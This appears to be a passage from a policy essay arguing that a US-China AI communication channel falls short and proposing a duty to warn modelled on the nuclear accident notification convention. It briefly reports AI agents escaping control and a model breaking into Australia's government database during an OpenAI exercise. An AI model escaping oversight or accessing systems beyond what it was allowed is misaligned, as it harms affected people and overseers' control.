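About four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and they would benefit from the channel if it prevented a war or helped stop a runaway agent early. Nearly all developers of frontier models are in the two countries, so an agreement between them covers most of the places where an accident could start, but far fewer of the places where it could do damage.

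A working line of communication between the United States and China would not have obliged anyone to tell Australia about the break-in at its government database. The break-in happened in June, during an exercise inside OpenAI, but Australia's prime minister did not announce it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached any individual's records. Australia is a close American ally, and a country with worse relations with the United States could expect even less notice.

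The channel also does not make an incident less likely. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two governments have made no commitment to slow development, and Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would not require companies to run any tests. A country could promptly report every escaped agent while continuing to build systems that escape. The channel could even weaken pressure for precautions if leaders cite it as proof that the danger is under control.

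Governments have cooperated before on the narrower problem of warning each other about a danger. When a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, Moscow said nothing for two days, and other countries first learned of the accident from radiation alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency of any nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The convention does not regulate how members run their reactors, and the United States and China both joined it.

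A similar duty to warn of AI incidents would require an agreed definition of an incident and an office to pass on the warnings, but no power over anyone's models. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for something close to this. If the administration objects only to outside control, it could accept such a duty on the same terms as the nuclear one. If it refuses, it objects even to sharing warnings with the whole world.
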